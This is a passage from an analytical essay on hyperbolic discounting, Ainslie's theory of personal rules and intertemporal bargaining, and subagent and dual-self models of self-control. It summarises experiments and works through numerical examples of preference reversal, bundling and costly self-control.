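Adults show hyperbolic discounting less consistently than the pigeon experiments suggest. In some studies of financial choices, exponential curves fit about half of the subjects' choices better than hyperbolic curves did. Ainslie replies that people learn to compensate for their temporary preferences and report valuations that already include the correction. He says he is surprised that people show hyperbolic preferences for money as often as they do.

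Experiments on animals and children also find hyperbolic discounting, which gives this reply some support. But the reply makes adult data a weak test of the theory, because adults who reverse their preferences are counted as evidence of the underlying curve and those who don't are assumed to have learned to overcome it. To test the claim, researchers would have to identify this learned compensation independently and show that reversals return without it.

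Estimates of how steeply people discount also predicted preference reversals poorly in one study. In *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*, Glautier and colleagues (2022) first estimated each person's discounting from choices between hypothetical sums of £820 and £1,000, then designed pairs of questions on which that person's preference should reverse. Very few of the 107 people in the final analysis reversed on these pairs, and most chose the smaller sum both times.

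The comparison between the exponential and hyperbolic curves gave mixed results. A single-rate exponential model fit the combined data best by a wide margin. Among individuals, the single-rate hyperbolic model was best for 42 people and the exponential one for 36. When the first set of choices was used to predict the second, the exponential model did better for only 32 of the 107 people. Glautier and colleagues suspect that the delays they asked about were too long, averaging about 54 months in the second stage compared with about four in the first, and reversals might have appeared at shorter delays. Still, a curve that fits someone's choices at one range of delays may predict poorly when that person will give in to temptation.

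The study also shows why a preference reversal does not prove that a discount curve is hyperbolic. People often discount small sums more steeply than large ones. Suppose a reward of 60 keeps half its value for each day of delay, and a reward of 100 that arrives a day later keeps 55 percent. When the 60 is available immediately, the values are 60 and 55, but three days earlier they are 7.5 and about 9.2. The preference reverses even though both curves are exponential. Ainslie objects that this requires the discount rate to depend on a reward's original size, even after the larger reward has shrunk to the present value of the smaller one.

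### Other explanations for impatience

Many psychologists attribute temptation to visceral arousal, a surge of appetite or emotion. There is good evidence that arousal makes people impatient, and sexual arousal can even make them more impatient for money. Ainslie doubts that arousal explains preference reversals in general. Cues precede almost every reward, so if the smell of cake reliably makes cake more attractive, the dieter should learn to expect this and value the cake more at noon too. People also put off paperwork and reverse their preferences about money that is months away, and strong appetite seems unlikely in either case.

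Random error in valuation does not explain the pattern well either. Exponential curves move further apart as two rewards draw near, so the same amount of noise should not cause more changes of preference. Ainslie points out that in experiments, preferences do change more as the rewards draw near.

The economist David Laibson's *beta-delta model* (1997) keeps exponential discounting but adds a fixed proportional penalty for any delay. An immediate reward has its full value A, and a reward D days away has the value βδ^D A, where β and δ are usually below 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1. Then 60 today is worth more than 100 tomorrow (60 against 50), but viewed from any earlier day, the 100 is worth more (50 against 30).

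In the beta-delta model, a preference can reverse only when the earlier reward becomes immediate. But Ainslie and Haendel (1983) reported reversals when neither reward was immediate. Some people preferred $50 in three months to $100 in nine months, but did not prefer $50 in twelve months to $100 in eighteen. Ainslie also objects that the measured curves are smooth, without the step in the model's curve. The difference matters little for the theory of interests, because a person with a beta-delta curve still has a diet interest and an ice-cream interest, although the ice-cream interest prevails only at the last moment.

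Explanations that involve no conflict of motives are more damaging. Noor (2009) suggests that many participants in experiments need money now. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar later to somebody who is short of money now and expects to spend slightly more later. In Noor's calibration, this expectation was enough to produce the extreme impatience seen in experiments, even without discounting the future.

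Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, argue that people often appear to discount hyperbolically because delayed payments are hard to evaluate. They asked 500 people to value payments due after various delays, and also "atemporal mirrors" of the same problems, which involved no delay. A mirror might offer $50 reduced by 4 percent twelve times, payable immediately. The correct value is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60, so any other answer is a mistake.

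Participants undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. This hyperbolic pattern was 86 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the problems with real delays, and answers to corresponding problems had a correlation of 0.34. When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta model to the mirrors, they got a β of 0.85, which economists would normally take as strong evidence of a bias towards the present.

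The delays in this comparison were hypothetical, but Enke and colleagues found similar signs of error in an experiment with 500 people and real food-delivery vouchers. Those who felt unsure of their answers, or who answered a repeated question differently, looked more hyperbolic. In a separate experiment with hypothetical money, impatience declined over longer delays only a tenth as much in confident and consistent decisions as in the rest. People also became more hyperbolic when the experimenters wrote the sums or dates as arithmetic problems.

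These results cast more doubt on curves fitted to people's valuations of money than on direct evidence of reversals. Enke and colleagues found that errors of this kind do not distort estimates from experiments that add a common delay to both payments. Kirby and Herrnstein's experiment had this structure, and so did the pigeon experiment, which did not require the birds to calculate. The case for interests is therefore strongest where researchers observe preferences change. A bowed curve alone could come from a person who applies a single set of preferences badly.

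### Many timescales in one brain

Jackson and Yariv's average of many exponential discounters may have a counterpart in the brain. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009), the neuroscientists Kurth-Nelson and Redish used such an average to build a simulated learner from many "micro-agents". Each micro-agent has its own exponential discount factor and its own estimates of how valuable different situations are, and they vote on what the whole agent does.

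Their simulations show why the separate estimates matter. A reinforcement learner often calculates the value of a situation from the value of the next one. Suppose a single hyperbolic discounter has a k of 1 per step. It multiplies a reward ten steps away by 1/11 if it treats the delay as one long wait, but by 1/1,024 if it passes through ten one-step situations, because it halves the value at each step. The same thing happens if all the micro-agents share one set of estimates, because they average their valuations again after every step. With separate estimates, each micro-agent applies its own discount factor ten times before the model averages the results, which gives about 1/11 in both cases.

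A brain that worked this way would contain lasting subagents with different degrees of patience. In *Don't Let Me Do That!* (2012), Kurth-Nelson and Redish argue that such a system also explains precommitment best. But their simulations do not show that animals are built like this, and in 2009 they left open whether real subjects discount a divided delay the same way as an undivided one.

Recordings from animals have since shown some of the variety that the model requires. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, studied dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks. These neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. Some discounted future rewards much more steeply than others, and a neuron's discount factor in one task correlated with its factor in the other, which suggests that the factor is a property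 of the neuron. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that dopamine signals in rats had different time horizons in different parts of the striatum, a brain region that helps to select actions.

Masset and colleagues propose that this variety could explain why humans and animals often do not discount exponentially. Even if it does, the neurons need not be interests in Ainslie's sense. A patient neuron and an impatient one may both respond to the same drop of water, whereas Ainslie's interests form around different rewards and may share a single k, as the 60 and the 100 did. The conflict he describes is between a person's preferences at different times, while the micro-agents can conflict at every moment. The recordings measured learning signals and do not show whether patient and impatient neurons ever push an animal towards different choices.

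## Personal rules as a source of consistency

The hyperbolic discounter who planned to wait for the 100 and then took the 60 faced only one choice, but most temptations recur. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, argues that someone who treats recurring temptations as a series can keep to her plans without anyone restraining her. She does this by setting herself a *personal rule*, a policy that makes each choice a test case for later choices of the same kind.

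### Adding up a series

Suppose the woman faces the choice between 60 now and 100 a day later four times, three days apart, and has to make all four choices today. Her k is still 1 per day, and she values each series by adding up the discounted values of its rewards.

| Choice | Value of the 60 | Value of the 100 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 50 |
| In 3 days | 15 | 20 |
| In 6 days | 8.6 | 12.5 |
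| In 9 days | 6 | 9.1 |
| Total | 89.6 | 91.6 |

She now prefers the larger reward every time, even today, although she would take the 60 if today's choice stood alone. In today's choice, the 60 is worth 10 more to her than the 100, but across the three later choices the larger rewards are worth 12 more in total. Valuing a whole series instead of one choice at a time is called *bundling*. In a series of only three choices, she would still have preferred the smaller rewards, by 83.6 to 82.5.

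Bundling makes no difference to the exponential discounter, who values the smaller rewards at 1.2 times the larger ones whether he chooses one at a time or all four together (68.6 against 57.1). But it does help a beta-delta discounter. With a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1, bundling just two choices is enough to make him prefer the larger rewards, which are worth 100 together, to the smaller ones, which are worth 90.

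### Just this once

In real life, the woman doesn't have to settle all four choices today. She can take the 60 now and plan to wait on the other three occasions, which is worth 60 + 20 + 12.5 + 9.1 = 101.6, more than either series in the table. In three days the same plan will look best again, and if she follows it every time, she will get four small rewards. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Breakdown of Will* identifies this "just this once" reasoning as the hard problem in Ainslie's theory of the will.

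Thinking about a series of choices can make people less patient if they believe that today's choice won't affect later ones. In *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, Khan and Dhar (2007) offered 80 students a free film rental, with a choice between highbrow films and lowbrow ones that were more fun but less worthwhile. Of the students who expected only one rental, 57.5 percent chose a lowbrow film, compared with 80 percent of those who expected another rental the following week. In further experiments, Khan and Dhar found that people overestimated how virtuously they would choose next time, and that this made them feel less guilty about indulging now.

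According to Ainslie, self-prediction blocks the exception. If the woman takes the 60 today, she has little reason to expect to choose differently in three days, when she will face the same choice in the same state of mind. If she expects all her choices to match today's, the plan worth 101.6 is not really open to her, and she has to choose between 91.6 and 89.6.

She need not be certain of this, but her prediction has to depend heavily on what she does today. Suppose she thinks the three later choices will all go the same way. She loses 10 by waiting today and would gain 12 in total by waiting on the later occasions. She should wait today only if doing so raises her estimate of the chance that she will wait later by more than 83 percentage points. In a series of ten choices, she would gain 22.9 by waiting on the nine later occasions, so a rise of 44 points is enough. A rule that covers many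 choices is therefore easier to keep than one that covers a few.

This also explains why some exceptions do no harm. A dieter who eats cake on her birthday learns little about what she will do on an ordinary Tuesday, so her prediction for Tuesday hardly changes.

### Bargaining with later selves

Ainslie compares the woman's situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The players here are the woman's successive selves, and a self cooperates by waiting for the 100. Today's self values the possible outcomes as follows.

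| | Later selves wait | Later selves take the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's self waits | 91.6 | 79.6 |
| Today's self takes the 60 | 101.6 | 89.6 |

Today's self gains 10 by taking the 60 instead of waiting, whatever the later selves do. But it would rather have every self wait than have none wait.

People who play this game repeatedly can sustain cooperation, because each can answer a defection with a defection. Ainslie gives the example of countries that avoid using nuclear weapons for fear of starting a general nuclear war, although no world government stops them. He calls the equivalent process within a person "intertemporal bargaining".

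The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that a later self cannot punish an earlier one, because the earlier self has already enjoyed the 60 and the later self cannot take it back. Ainslie accepts this but argues that lost confidence has the same effect as punishment. A later self that remembers the lapse no longer expects the rule to succeed, so it has less reason to wait and takes the 60 out of self-interest. Today's self wants the later selves to wait, so the prospect of discouraging them deters it as much as the prospect of punishment would.

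Even so, the bargain can fail if the woman knows which choice is the last. She will take the 60 then, because no later choice depends on it. On the occasion before, she will know that the last choice is lost whatever she does, so she will take the 60 then too, and so on back to today. A series with no known end avoids this problem, but Bénabou and Tirole (2004) point out in *Willpower and Personal Rules* that the endless game has infinitely many equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that no self would gain by departing from alone. The selves might always wait, never wait or do something in between, and we can't tell from the game alone which will happen.

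### Is a precedent a cause or a sign?

The psychologist John Monterosso devised a thought experiment to show that precedent matters. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her how much she will smoke in the future, whatever she does now. If she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, refusing the cigarette seems pointless. If she will never smoke again after today, smoking it seems harmless. So she has a reason to refuse it only while her future smoking is in doubt.

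The table of outcomes gives the same result, since the option worth 60 is better by 10 whichever way the later choices are fixed. Ainslie concludes that the smoker's choice matters as a precedent. But the angel rules out every way this cigarette could affect later smoking, including ordinary addiction, in which one cigarette strengthens the craving for the next. So the example shows that she is protecting her future abstinence, but not that the threat to it comes from self-prediction.

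A precedent might also predict later choices without influencing them. Suppose the woman already has either a strong will or a weak one, and this alone determines all her choices. Waiting today would then be evidence that her will is strong, but it would not strengthen it. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what it indicates, would count this evidence as a reason to wait, while causal decision theorists, who judge an act by its effects, would not.

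People sometimes act to get good news about themselves. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky (1984) in which people held a hand in very cold water. Those who believed tolerating the cold was a sign of a healthy heart kept their hand in longer, and those who believed it was a sign of a bad heart took it out sooner. Neither group could change the condition of their hearts this way.

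Ainslie's answer to Bratman, however, is causal. The lapse lowers the woman's confidence, which changes what she does next. This also partly answers another of Bratman's worries, which is still pressing according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The worry is that her waiting yesterday is evidence that she will wait today, but evidence about what she will do is not a reason to do it. Ainslie can reply that her prediction affects how much she has to lose. If she expects to keep the rule in future, a lapse today puts 12 units of value at risk, which is an ordinary reason to wait.

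The prediction is partly self-fulfilling. A woman who expects to succeed waits because she has a lot to lose, while another with the same discount curve who expects to fail has nothing to lose and takes the 60. Ainslie describes a dieter whose confidence rises when she guesses that she can resist a dish, then collapses when she thinks of a plausible loophole and realises that she may use it. He argues that when the incentives are closely balanced, even the person herself cannot predict her choice from the rewards alone.

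### Experiments with bundled choices

Ainslie's theory holds that bundling choices makes people choose more patiently, and that people bundle their own choices by treating each one as a precedent. These two claims need separate evidence. Experimenters can test the first by making one choice settle a whole series.

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats a choice between two levers. One delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar water immediately, and the other delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. Each press produced one reward in some sessions and three in others, delivered at six-second intervals with no chance to change levers in between. A rat with a hyperbolic discount rate (k) of 1 per second should value the single delayed reward as much as 37.5 microlitres now. With three rewards per press, each immediate reward would have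 to be about 51 microlitres to match the delayed ones.

The rats chose the delayed reward more often when one press determined three rewards. The difference was clearest when the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres, a range in which the rats did not overwhelmingly prefer either lever. The difference was highly significant in the first half of the 72 sessions (F = 31.9, p < 0.001) and weaker in the second half (F = 7.0, p = 0.03), when the two kinds of session came in the reverse order. Rats presumably do not make resolutions, so Ainslie takes the result to show that the extra patience comes from the discount curve itself.

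Kirby and Guastello (2001) tested both claims with students. According to Bénabou and Tirole, the researchers first found a pair of sums for each student such that the student preferred the smaller sum now to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days. They then offered the immediate choice again and told the students that they would face it four more times, at ten-day intervals.

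| What the experimenters told the students | Share who switched to the larger, later sum |
|---|---|
| They could choose afresh each time | 33% |
| They could choose afresh, but today's choice was the best indication of later ones | 46% |
| Today's choice would settle all five | 84% |

The 84 percent is good evidence that adding up a series makes people more patient, but the evidence for self-prediction is much weaker. Telling students that their choice was a precedent raised the share by 13 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of that size. Bénabou and Tirole take the 33 percent as a sign that people link their choices without prompting. But the experimenters had picked pairs of sums on which each student had earlier been impatient, so some students may have switched simply because their answers were inconsistent.

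Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, used the same three conditions with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers at the University of Cape Town. The participants made four choices, two weeks apart, between a smaller, sooner sum of real money and a larger, later one. Smokers chose the larger, later sums more often when the experimenters suggested that they think of the choices as a series, and also when the first choice settled all four. The effect grew with experience. Non-smokers showed no such change, perhaps because they already thought of the choices as a series, as Hofmeyr and colleagues had expected. However, each condition had only about ten smokers.

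The earlier experiments on people had a flaw. A bundle of five rewards is worth more in total than one, and people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so the larger total alone could have made people more patient. In a larger study, *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) therefore kept the totals constant. They asked 252 people to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, paid in one, three or nine instalments. People accepted longer delays when there were more instalments, and the average increase was close to what the hyperbolic formula predicts. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022) reports a similar effect in 302 smokers, and the effect was stronger for losses. A dieter or smoker may therefore find it more effective to add up the harm from giving in than the benefits of holding out.

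*Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) reports strong support for bundling from a real-money experiment designed to separate it from precommitment and from the effect of larger sums. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* had found positive results in three of four earlier experiments. Effects were smaller when experimenters only suggested a series of choices than when they imposed one.

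Ainslie concedes that the results have not been dramatic with short series and fairly small rewards. He thinks real resolutions are hard to reproduce in a laboratory because they depend on a person's whole history of keeping and breaking them.

Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019) came closest to observing self-prediction directly. They had 200 adults do long, boring tasks in two sessions a week apart. Before each session, the participants said how much they intended to do and how much they expected to do. They also estimated how much the first session would change these figures for the second. People who treat their own behaviour as evidence should expect to learn from it, but the participants expected to learn little. Ainslie objects that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably did not think of their intentions as resolutions. This objection is fair, but it leaves self-prediction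 with much less experimental support than bundling.

### When a rule holds

Bénabou and Tirole model how self-prediction can enforce a rule. Their model assumes that people remember their own motives poorly. They cite research in which patients' reports of pain during medical procedures differed systematically from their later judgments of the same experience. If people cannot recall how strong a temptation felt, they have to judge their willpower by what they did.

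Suppose a student has work to do on Saturday and Sunday. Each morning she can start work or go out with friends, which is worth 40 to her (a in the model). If she starts, she chooses in the afternoon whether to finish or give up. Finishing brings 15 in discomfort (c) and a later benefit of 75 (B). Doing some work is better than doing none, so giving up still brings a later benefit of 45 (b).

Temptation makes immediate costs and rewards feel larger than they are. In the morning, going out feels worth 50 to the student. In the afternoon, the discomfort feels like 25 if she has a strong will and 32 if she has a weak one. In the model, the felt discomfort is the actual discomfort, c, divided by β, which is 0.6 for a strong will and about 0.47 for a weak one. The student learns how strong her will is only when the craving comes, and by the next day she can no longer recall it.

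On Sunday afternoon, she has no reputation left to protect. Finishing brings an extra 30, so she finishes if her will is strong and gives up if it is weak. On Sunday morning, starting work is therefore worth 60 to her if her will is strong and 45 if it is weak, while going out feels worth 50. She starts work only if she believes there is at least a one-in-three chance that her will is strong.

Now suppose that she has a weak will and is struggling on Saturday afternoon. Finishing would bring an extra 30 but feels as if it costs 32, so on that day's merits she would give up. But if she gives up and remembers it, she will know on Sunday that her will is weak, and she will go out. From Saturday's point of view, that is worth 40, whereas even half a day's work on Sunday would be worth 45. Giving up therefore puts 5 at risk. If she will remember the lapse with probability λ, she finishes when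 5λ is at least 2, which means when λ is at least 0.4. The general condition is

c/β − (B − b) ≤ δλ(b − a),

where β belongs to the weak-willed student and δ is the ordinary discount on the second day. The left side is the amount by which temptation exceeds the day's benefit, and the right side is the expected cost of losing confidence.

This calculation assumes that she started the weekend with enough confidence to work on Sunday. Suppose instead that she initially sees only a one in four chance that she has a strong will, and that she never forgets a lapse. If weak-willed students always finished on Saturday, she would learn nothing from finishing and would still go out on Sunday. In equilibrium, a weak-willed student finishes two times in three. Finishing then raises her estimate to one in three, and she starts work on Sunday two times in five. If her initial estimate were much lower than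 one in four, she would not even start on Saturday.

The rule can hold even though everyone knows that Sunday is the last day. No later self punishes an earlier one, and the student's reasoning is causal throughout, because what she does on Saturday changes what she believes on Sunday. But the mechanism depends on her not remembering exactly how strong Saturday's craving was. If she could remember, she would learn nothing new about her will from finishing, and if her will was weak she would give up.

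In the model, keeping a record makes a lapse harder to forget, which raises λ. Behaviour therapists have often observed that patients give in less when they write down each lapse. Outside control can make giving in more likely. If the student's parents force her to finish on Saturday, she learns nothing about her will. Her estimate stays at one in four and she goes out on Sunday, whereas she might have worked if she had finished by choice. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether self-reputation is what enforces personal rules, and cite Kirby and Guastello's experiment as the nearest thing to a test.

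### Excuses, bright lines and compulsion

Suppose the student may fall ill on Saturday, which would make working much more unpleasant. A flexible rule would let her stop when she is ill but not otherwise. Bénabou and Tirole show that a confident person can keep such a rule if she can tell afterwards whether her excuse was genuine. If she can always convince herself on Sunday that she was ill on Saturday, the flexible rule no longer works, and she has less self-control when she is well, works needlessly when she is ill, or both.

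A student can avoid arguments about excuses with a *bright line*, a rule such as "work every day" that allows no exceptions and makes any lapse obvious. A bright line can even remove the temptation. Dar and colleagues found that Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath felt no urge to smoke that day, although their urges were strong at other times. But a bright line also requires the student to work when she is ill and would be right to rest.

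At worst, a rule can have this drawback without the benefit. Under what Bénabou and Tirole call a compulsive rule, strong-willed people persevere even when it is very hard, because they fear seeming weak to themselves, while weak-willed people give in anyway. Perseverance may then do more harm than good, even by the person's own calm judgment beforehand. Bénabou and Tirole mention misers, workaholics and anorexics, and find that this pattern is more likely when self-confidence is low and excuses are hard to check.

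Some people seem to know that their rules are too strict. Kivetz and Simonson (2002) let people choose the prize they would receive if they won a lottery. About a quarter chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash worth at least as much. They explained that they would have spent the cash on something sensible, such as rent. These people were using precommitment to make sure they enjoyed themselves.

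Rules also make lapses more damaging. One biscuit does little harm to a diet, but a dieter who breaks a rule by eating it also loses some of her confidence that she can diet at all, and may go on to finish the packet. Something similar may happen with alcohol. Maisto and colleagues (1977) found that craving followed people's belief that they had drunk alcohol, not the alcohol itself. Bénabou and Tirole cite psychologists who argue that "Just Say No" campaigns can backfire because people who believe that any lapse is a total failure have no reason to stop at one.

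People who break a personal rule try to limit the damage by reinterpreting what happened. A student who loses her nerve when she tries to speak in class may decide that she can't talk in class. This protects her confidence in her courage elsewhere, but she also stops trying to speak. Other people forget the lapse or invent an excuse for it, which protects their confidence but weakens the rule, because the prospect of a lapse doesn't deter people who won't remember it. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists rigidity, self-deception and a loss of appetite among the side effects that Ainslie attributes to the will. The loss of appetite means that people who become very good at obtaining rewards may enjoy them less.

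### Consistency within a category

A successful rule can make someone look like a coherent agent. If the woman waits for the 100 every time, an observer could describe her choices with one utility function and a modest, constant discount rate. But her underlying discount curve has not changed, so the description will fail when she meets a temptation she does not count as part of the series.

Her discount curve and the rewards do not determine which choices belong to the series. In the original example, she waits if she groups four choices together but takes the 60 if she groups only three. She might count cake at a wedding as a lapse or as an exception, and either answer could be self-confirming. Two people with the same preferences over rewards can therefore behave differently because they group their choices differently. An expected utility maximiser would choose the same way however she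 grouped her options, provided the grouping did not change their consequences.

A compulsive miser who saves every penny may be perfectly consistent. A utility function that places a very high value on savings would fit his behaviour, so he is coherent in the technical sense, at least about money. But if he would have preferred in advance to spend more, that function does not describe what he wanted his rule to achieve.

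Rules that work well separately can also produce inconsistency when combined. Many people keep separate mental budgets for food, rent and entertainment. Heath and Soll (1996) found that students would pay less for entertainment if they had already bought something else in that category, but not if they had lost the same amount to a parking ticket, even though they had the same amount of money left in both cases. These budgets may prevent overspending, but they make a student's choices depend on labels as well as on what she can afford.

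Camerer and colleagues (1997) found that many New York taxi drivers stopped for the day once they had earned a target amount. The target may be a personal rule that keeps a tired driver from going home early. The economist Henry Farber later disputed the finding, but any driver who does follow such a rule works longest on slow days, when an hour brings in least, and goes home early on busy ones. Even if he never breaks the rule, he could earn the same over a month in fewer hours by working longer on busy days and less on slow ones.

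## Control by a dominant subagent

Personal rules can work without one subagent controlling the others. The woman's successive selves wait for the 100 because each has something to lose, though any of them could still defect. A simpler explanation of unity is *dominance*, in which one subagent controls the whole agent's choices. Dominance can be permanent, with the same subagent always deciding, or momentary, with control going to whichever subagent is strongest at the time.

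### Permanent and momentary control

A composite agent permanently controlled by one subagent is as coherent as that subagent. Jackson and Yariv's theorem implies that a composite agent needs something close to this permanent control to be time-consistent. But permanent control by one subagent can leave other needs unmet, so an animal always controlled by hunger would die of thirst.

Momentary dominance avoids this but can cause dithering. Suppose an animal lives on a path ten steps long, with food at one end and water at the other, and always acts on its stronger drive. Each step raises both drives by 0.1, and each mouthful of food or water lowers the matching drive by 2. The animal starts at the food with a hunger of 20 and a thirst of 19. One mouthful cuts its hunger to 18, so it walks to the water, arriving with a hunger of 19 and a thirst of 20. One mouthful of water cuts its thirst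 to 18, so it walks back. It reaches the food with a hunger of 20 and a thirst of 19, as it started, so the cycle can repeat forever. If it had taken ten mouthfuls at each end, it would have had a hunger of 1 and no thirst after one crossing.

The animal dithers less if the drive in control weakens its rival. If hunger subtracts 6 from thirst while the animal is eating, it takes four mouthfuls before it leaves. Kaj Sotala describes a similar mechanism in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, drawing on work by the neuroscientist Peter Redgrave and others. In this model, brain systems send competing bids to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. A strong bid inhibits its rivals until one action is dominant enough to go ahead.

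Sotala adds that some systems' bids have more weight because their concerns matter more. Suppose a diner's hunger system is 60 percent confident that she should keep eating, and her threat system is 10 percent confident that she should run. If the threat system's bids count ten times as much, she runs. The competition therefore does something like an expected utility calculation, although no subagent performs it.

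The weights may suit an environment that the person has left. Sotala imagines Eric, who learned as a child that refusing requests was unsafe. A subagent that Sotala calls a protector still makes him agree to everything. When this overwhelms him as an adult, a second protector makes him avoid people who might ask for something, and a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an excuse. Eric's planning subagent may see a better solution, but the protectors override it.

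Sotala calls people coherent if they switch to a better strategy when they become aware of one, which is a weaker requirement than maximising one utility function. On this account, akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, happens when some subagents favour a change and others remain unconvinced, which is why good advice often fails. But if every failure to change reflects the system's overall judgment, the system can never act against that judgment. To test the account, researchers would need to measure the subagents' bids separately from the behaviour those bids are supposed to explain.

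The AI researcher Marvin Minsky, whom Sotala quotes, thought that letting one subagent rule permanently would be dangerous. Minsky once fought off sleep by imagining that a rival was about to solve the problem he was working on. He described this as the subagent Work using Anger to stop Sleep, and argued that if Work could switch Sleep off directly, people would soon wear out their bodies.

### A planner and a doer

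Economists have usually put a farsighted subagent in charge but made control difficult. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1977; journal version 1981) models a person as an organisation containing a farsighted planner and a myopic doer. Shefrin describes it as the first formal economic model of a two-system approach to individual choice. The paper compares the conflict between planner and doer to that between a firm's owners and its managers, and argues that people and firms use the same techniques to deal with it. For example, an owner may limit a manager's spending, and a planner may put money into a pension that the doer cannot touch. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) distinguishes failures of self-control from errors of reasoning, since a person may work out the best plan and still fail to carry it out.

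Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, model the conflict as a game between one long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each acting in only one period. Each period has two steps.

1. The long-run self chooses how much self-control to use. This changes the short-run self's preferences for that period, at a cost in utility to both.
2. The short-run self takes the action it now prefers.

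The selves value present outcomes in the same way, but only the long-run self cares about the future. In the simplest version, the cost of control is

γ × (present utility of the most tempting option − present utility of the chosen option),

where a larger γ makes control more expensive.

Suppose γ is 1, the long-run self does not discount the future, and the woman can have 60 now or 100 tomorrow. Waiting requires resisting 60 units of present utility, which reduces its value to 100 − 60 = 40, so she takes the 60. If she has to make a binding choice a day earlier, neither reward tempts that day's short-run self, so she loses almost no utility to self-control. She then chooses the 100, and her preference has reversed without hyperbolic discounting.

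Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game between the two selves has the same outcome as if a single agent maximised the discounted sum of short-run utilities minus control costs. The solution is usually unique, whereas games between many beta-delta selves can have several equilibria.

Their savings example shows how much control costs can raise spending. A person with logarithmic utility can spend all her wealth in any period. She saves a fraction δ / (1 + (1 − δ)γ) of it, where δ is her long-run discount factor. With a δ of 0.9, she spends 10 percent per period if control has no cost (γ = 0) and 18 percent if γ is 1.

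If the short-run self is completely myopic, what tempts it depends on how long the model's periods last. A cake that arrives in two minutes is a temptation if periods last an hour, but not if they last a minute. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, show that the original model is too sensitive to such timing, and that the problem disappears if the short-run self cares somewhat about the future.

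### Temptation and the ranking of outcomes

When control is costly, an option's value can depend on what else is available. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, imagine someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but expects to crave a hamburger at lunchtime. One utility function, u, gives the value of each meal if she can commit herself to it, and another, v, measures how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

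U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the meals on the menu. The first maximum picks out the meal she will choose, and the second picks out the most tempting one.

Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, while v is 1 and 5. If both are available, she chooses the vegetarian dish, because its u and v add up to 11, compared with 9 for the hamburger. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10 to her, and one with only the hamburger is worth 4. Having to resist the hamburger lowers the value of the menu with both dishes from 10 to 6. She would therefore rather go to a vegetarian restaurant, even though she would eat the same meal at either place.

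A ranking of meals alone cannot explain her choice of restaurant, because the vegetarian dish is worth 10 to her at one restaurant and 6 at the other. But her preferences over menus can still be coherent. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, these preferences satisfy versions of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They also satisfy a condition called set betweenness, which requires a combined menu to be no better than the better of the two original menus and no worse than the worse one.

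Her lunchtime choices are also consistent. She always takes the meal with the highest u + v, because the strongest temptation on the menu lowers the value of every choice by the same amount. This changes if each further bit of resistance is harder than the last. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with an example from Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini involving broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream. Suppose the long-run values of the three foods are 20, 14 and 5, their temptation values are 0, 2 and 4, and the cost of control is the square of the temptation she resists.

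| Menu | Broccoli | Yogurt | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli and yogurt | 20 − 4 = 16 | 14 | Not offered |
| All three | 20 − 16 = 4 | 14 − 4 = 10 | 5 |

She chooses broccoli from the shorter menu and yogurt from the longer one. No ranking of the three foods fits both choices, although her long-run values and temptations never changed. Noor and Takeoka (2010), in *Uphill self-control*, similarly describe a dieter who turns down a small dessert but takes it as a compromise when a large one is also available. They show that such an agent can still have complete and transitive preferences over menus but violates the independence axiom.

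Dekel and colleagues explain the same pattern by supposing that the agent doesn't know in advance what will tempt her. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that the cost of control rises in this way.

Rising self-control costs could also explain the Allais paradox. *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2011) assumes that the short-run self prefers the safer option. When the chance of winning is high, the safe $2,400 is hard to resist. When the chance is only about a third, the temptation is weaker, so the long-run self can choose the gamble with the higher expected payoff. Two selves with consistent preferences can therefore violate the independence axiom together.

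### Rule by an earlier self

Precommitment can avoid the cost of control. In Fudenberg and Levine's example, a woman goes to the bank before going to a nightclub. Nothing tempts her at the bank, so she withdraws exactly as much as she wants to spend. She then spends it all at the nightclub and needs no self-control.

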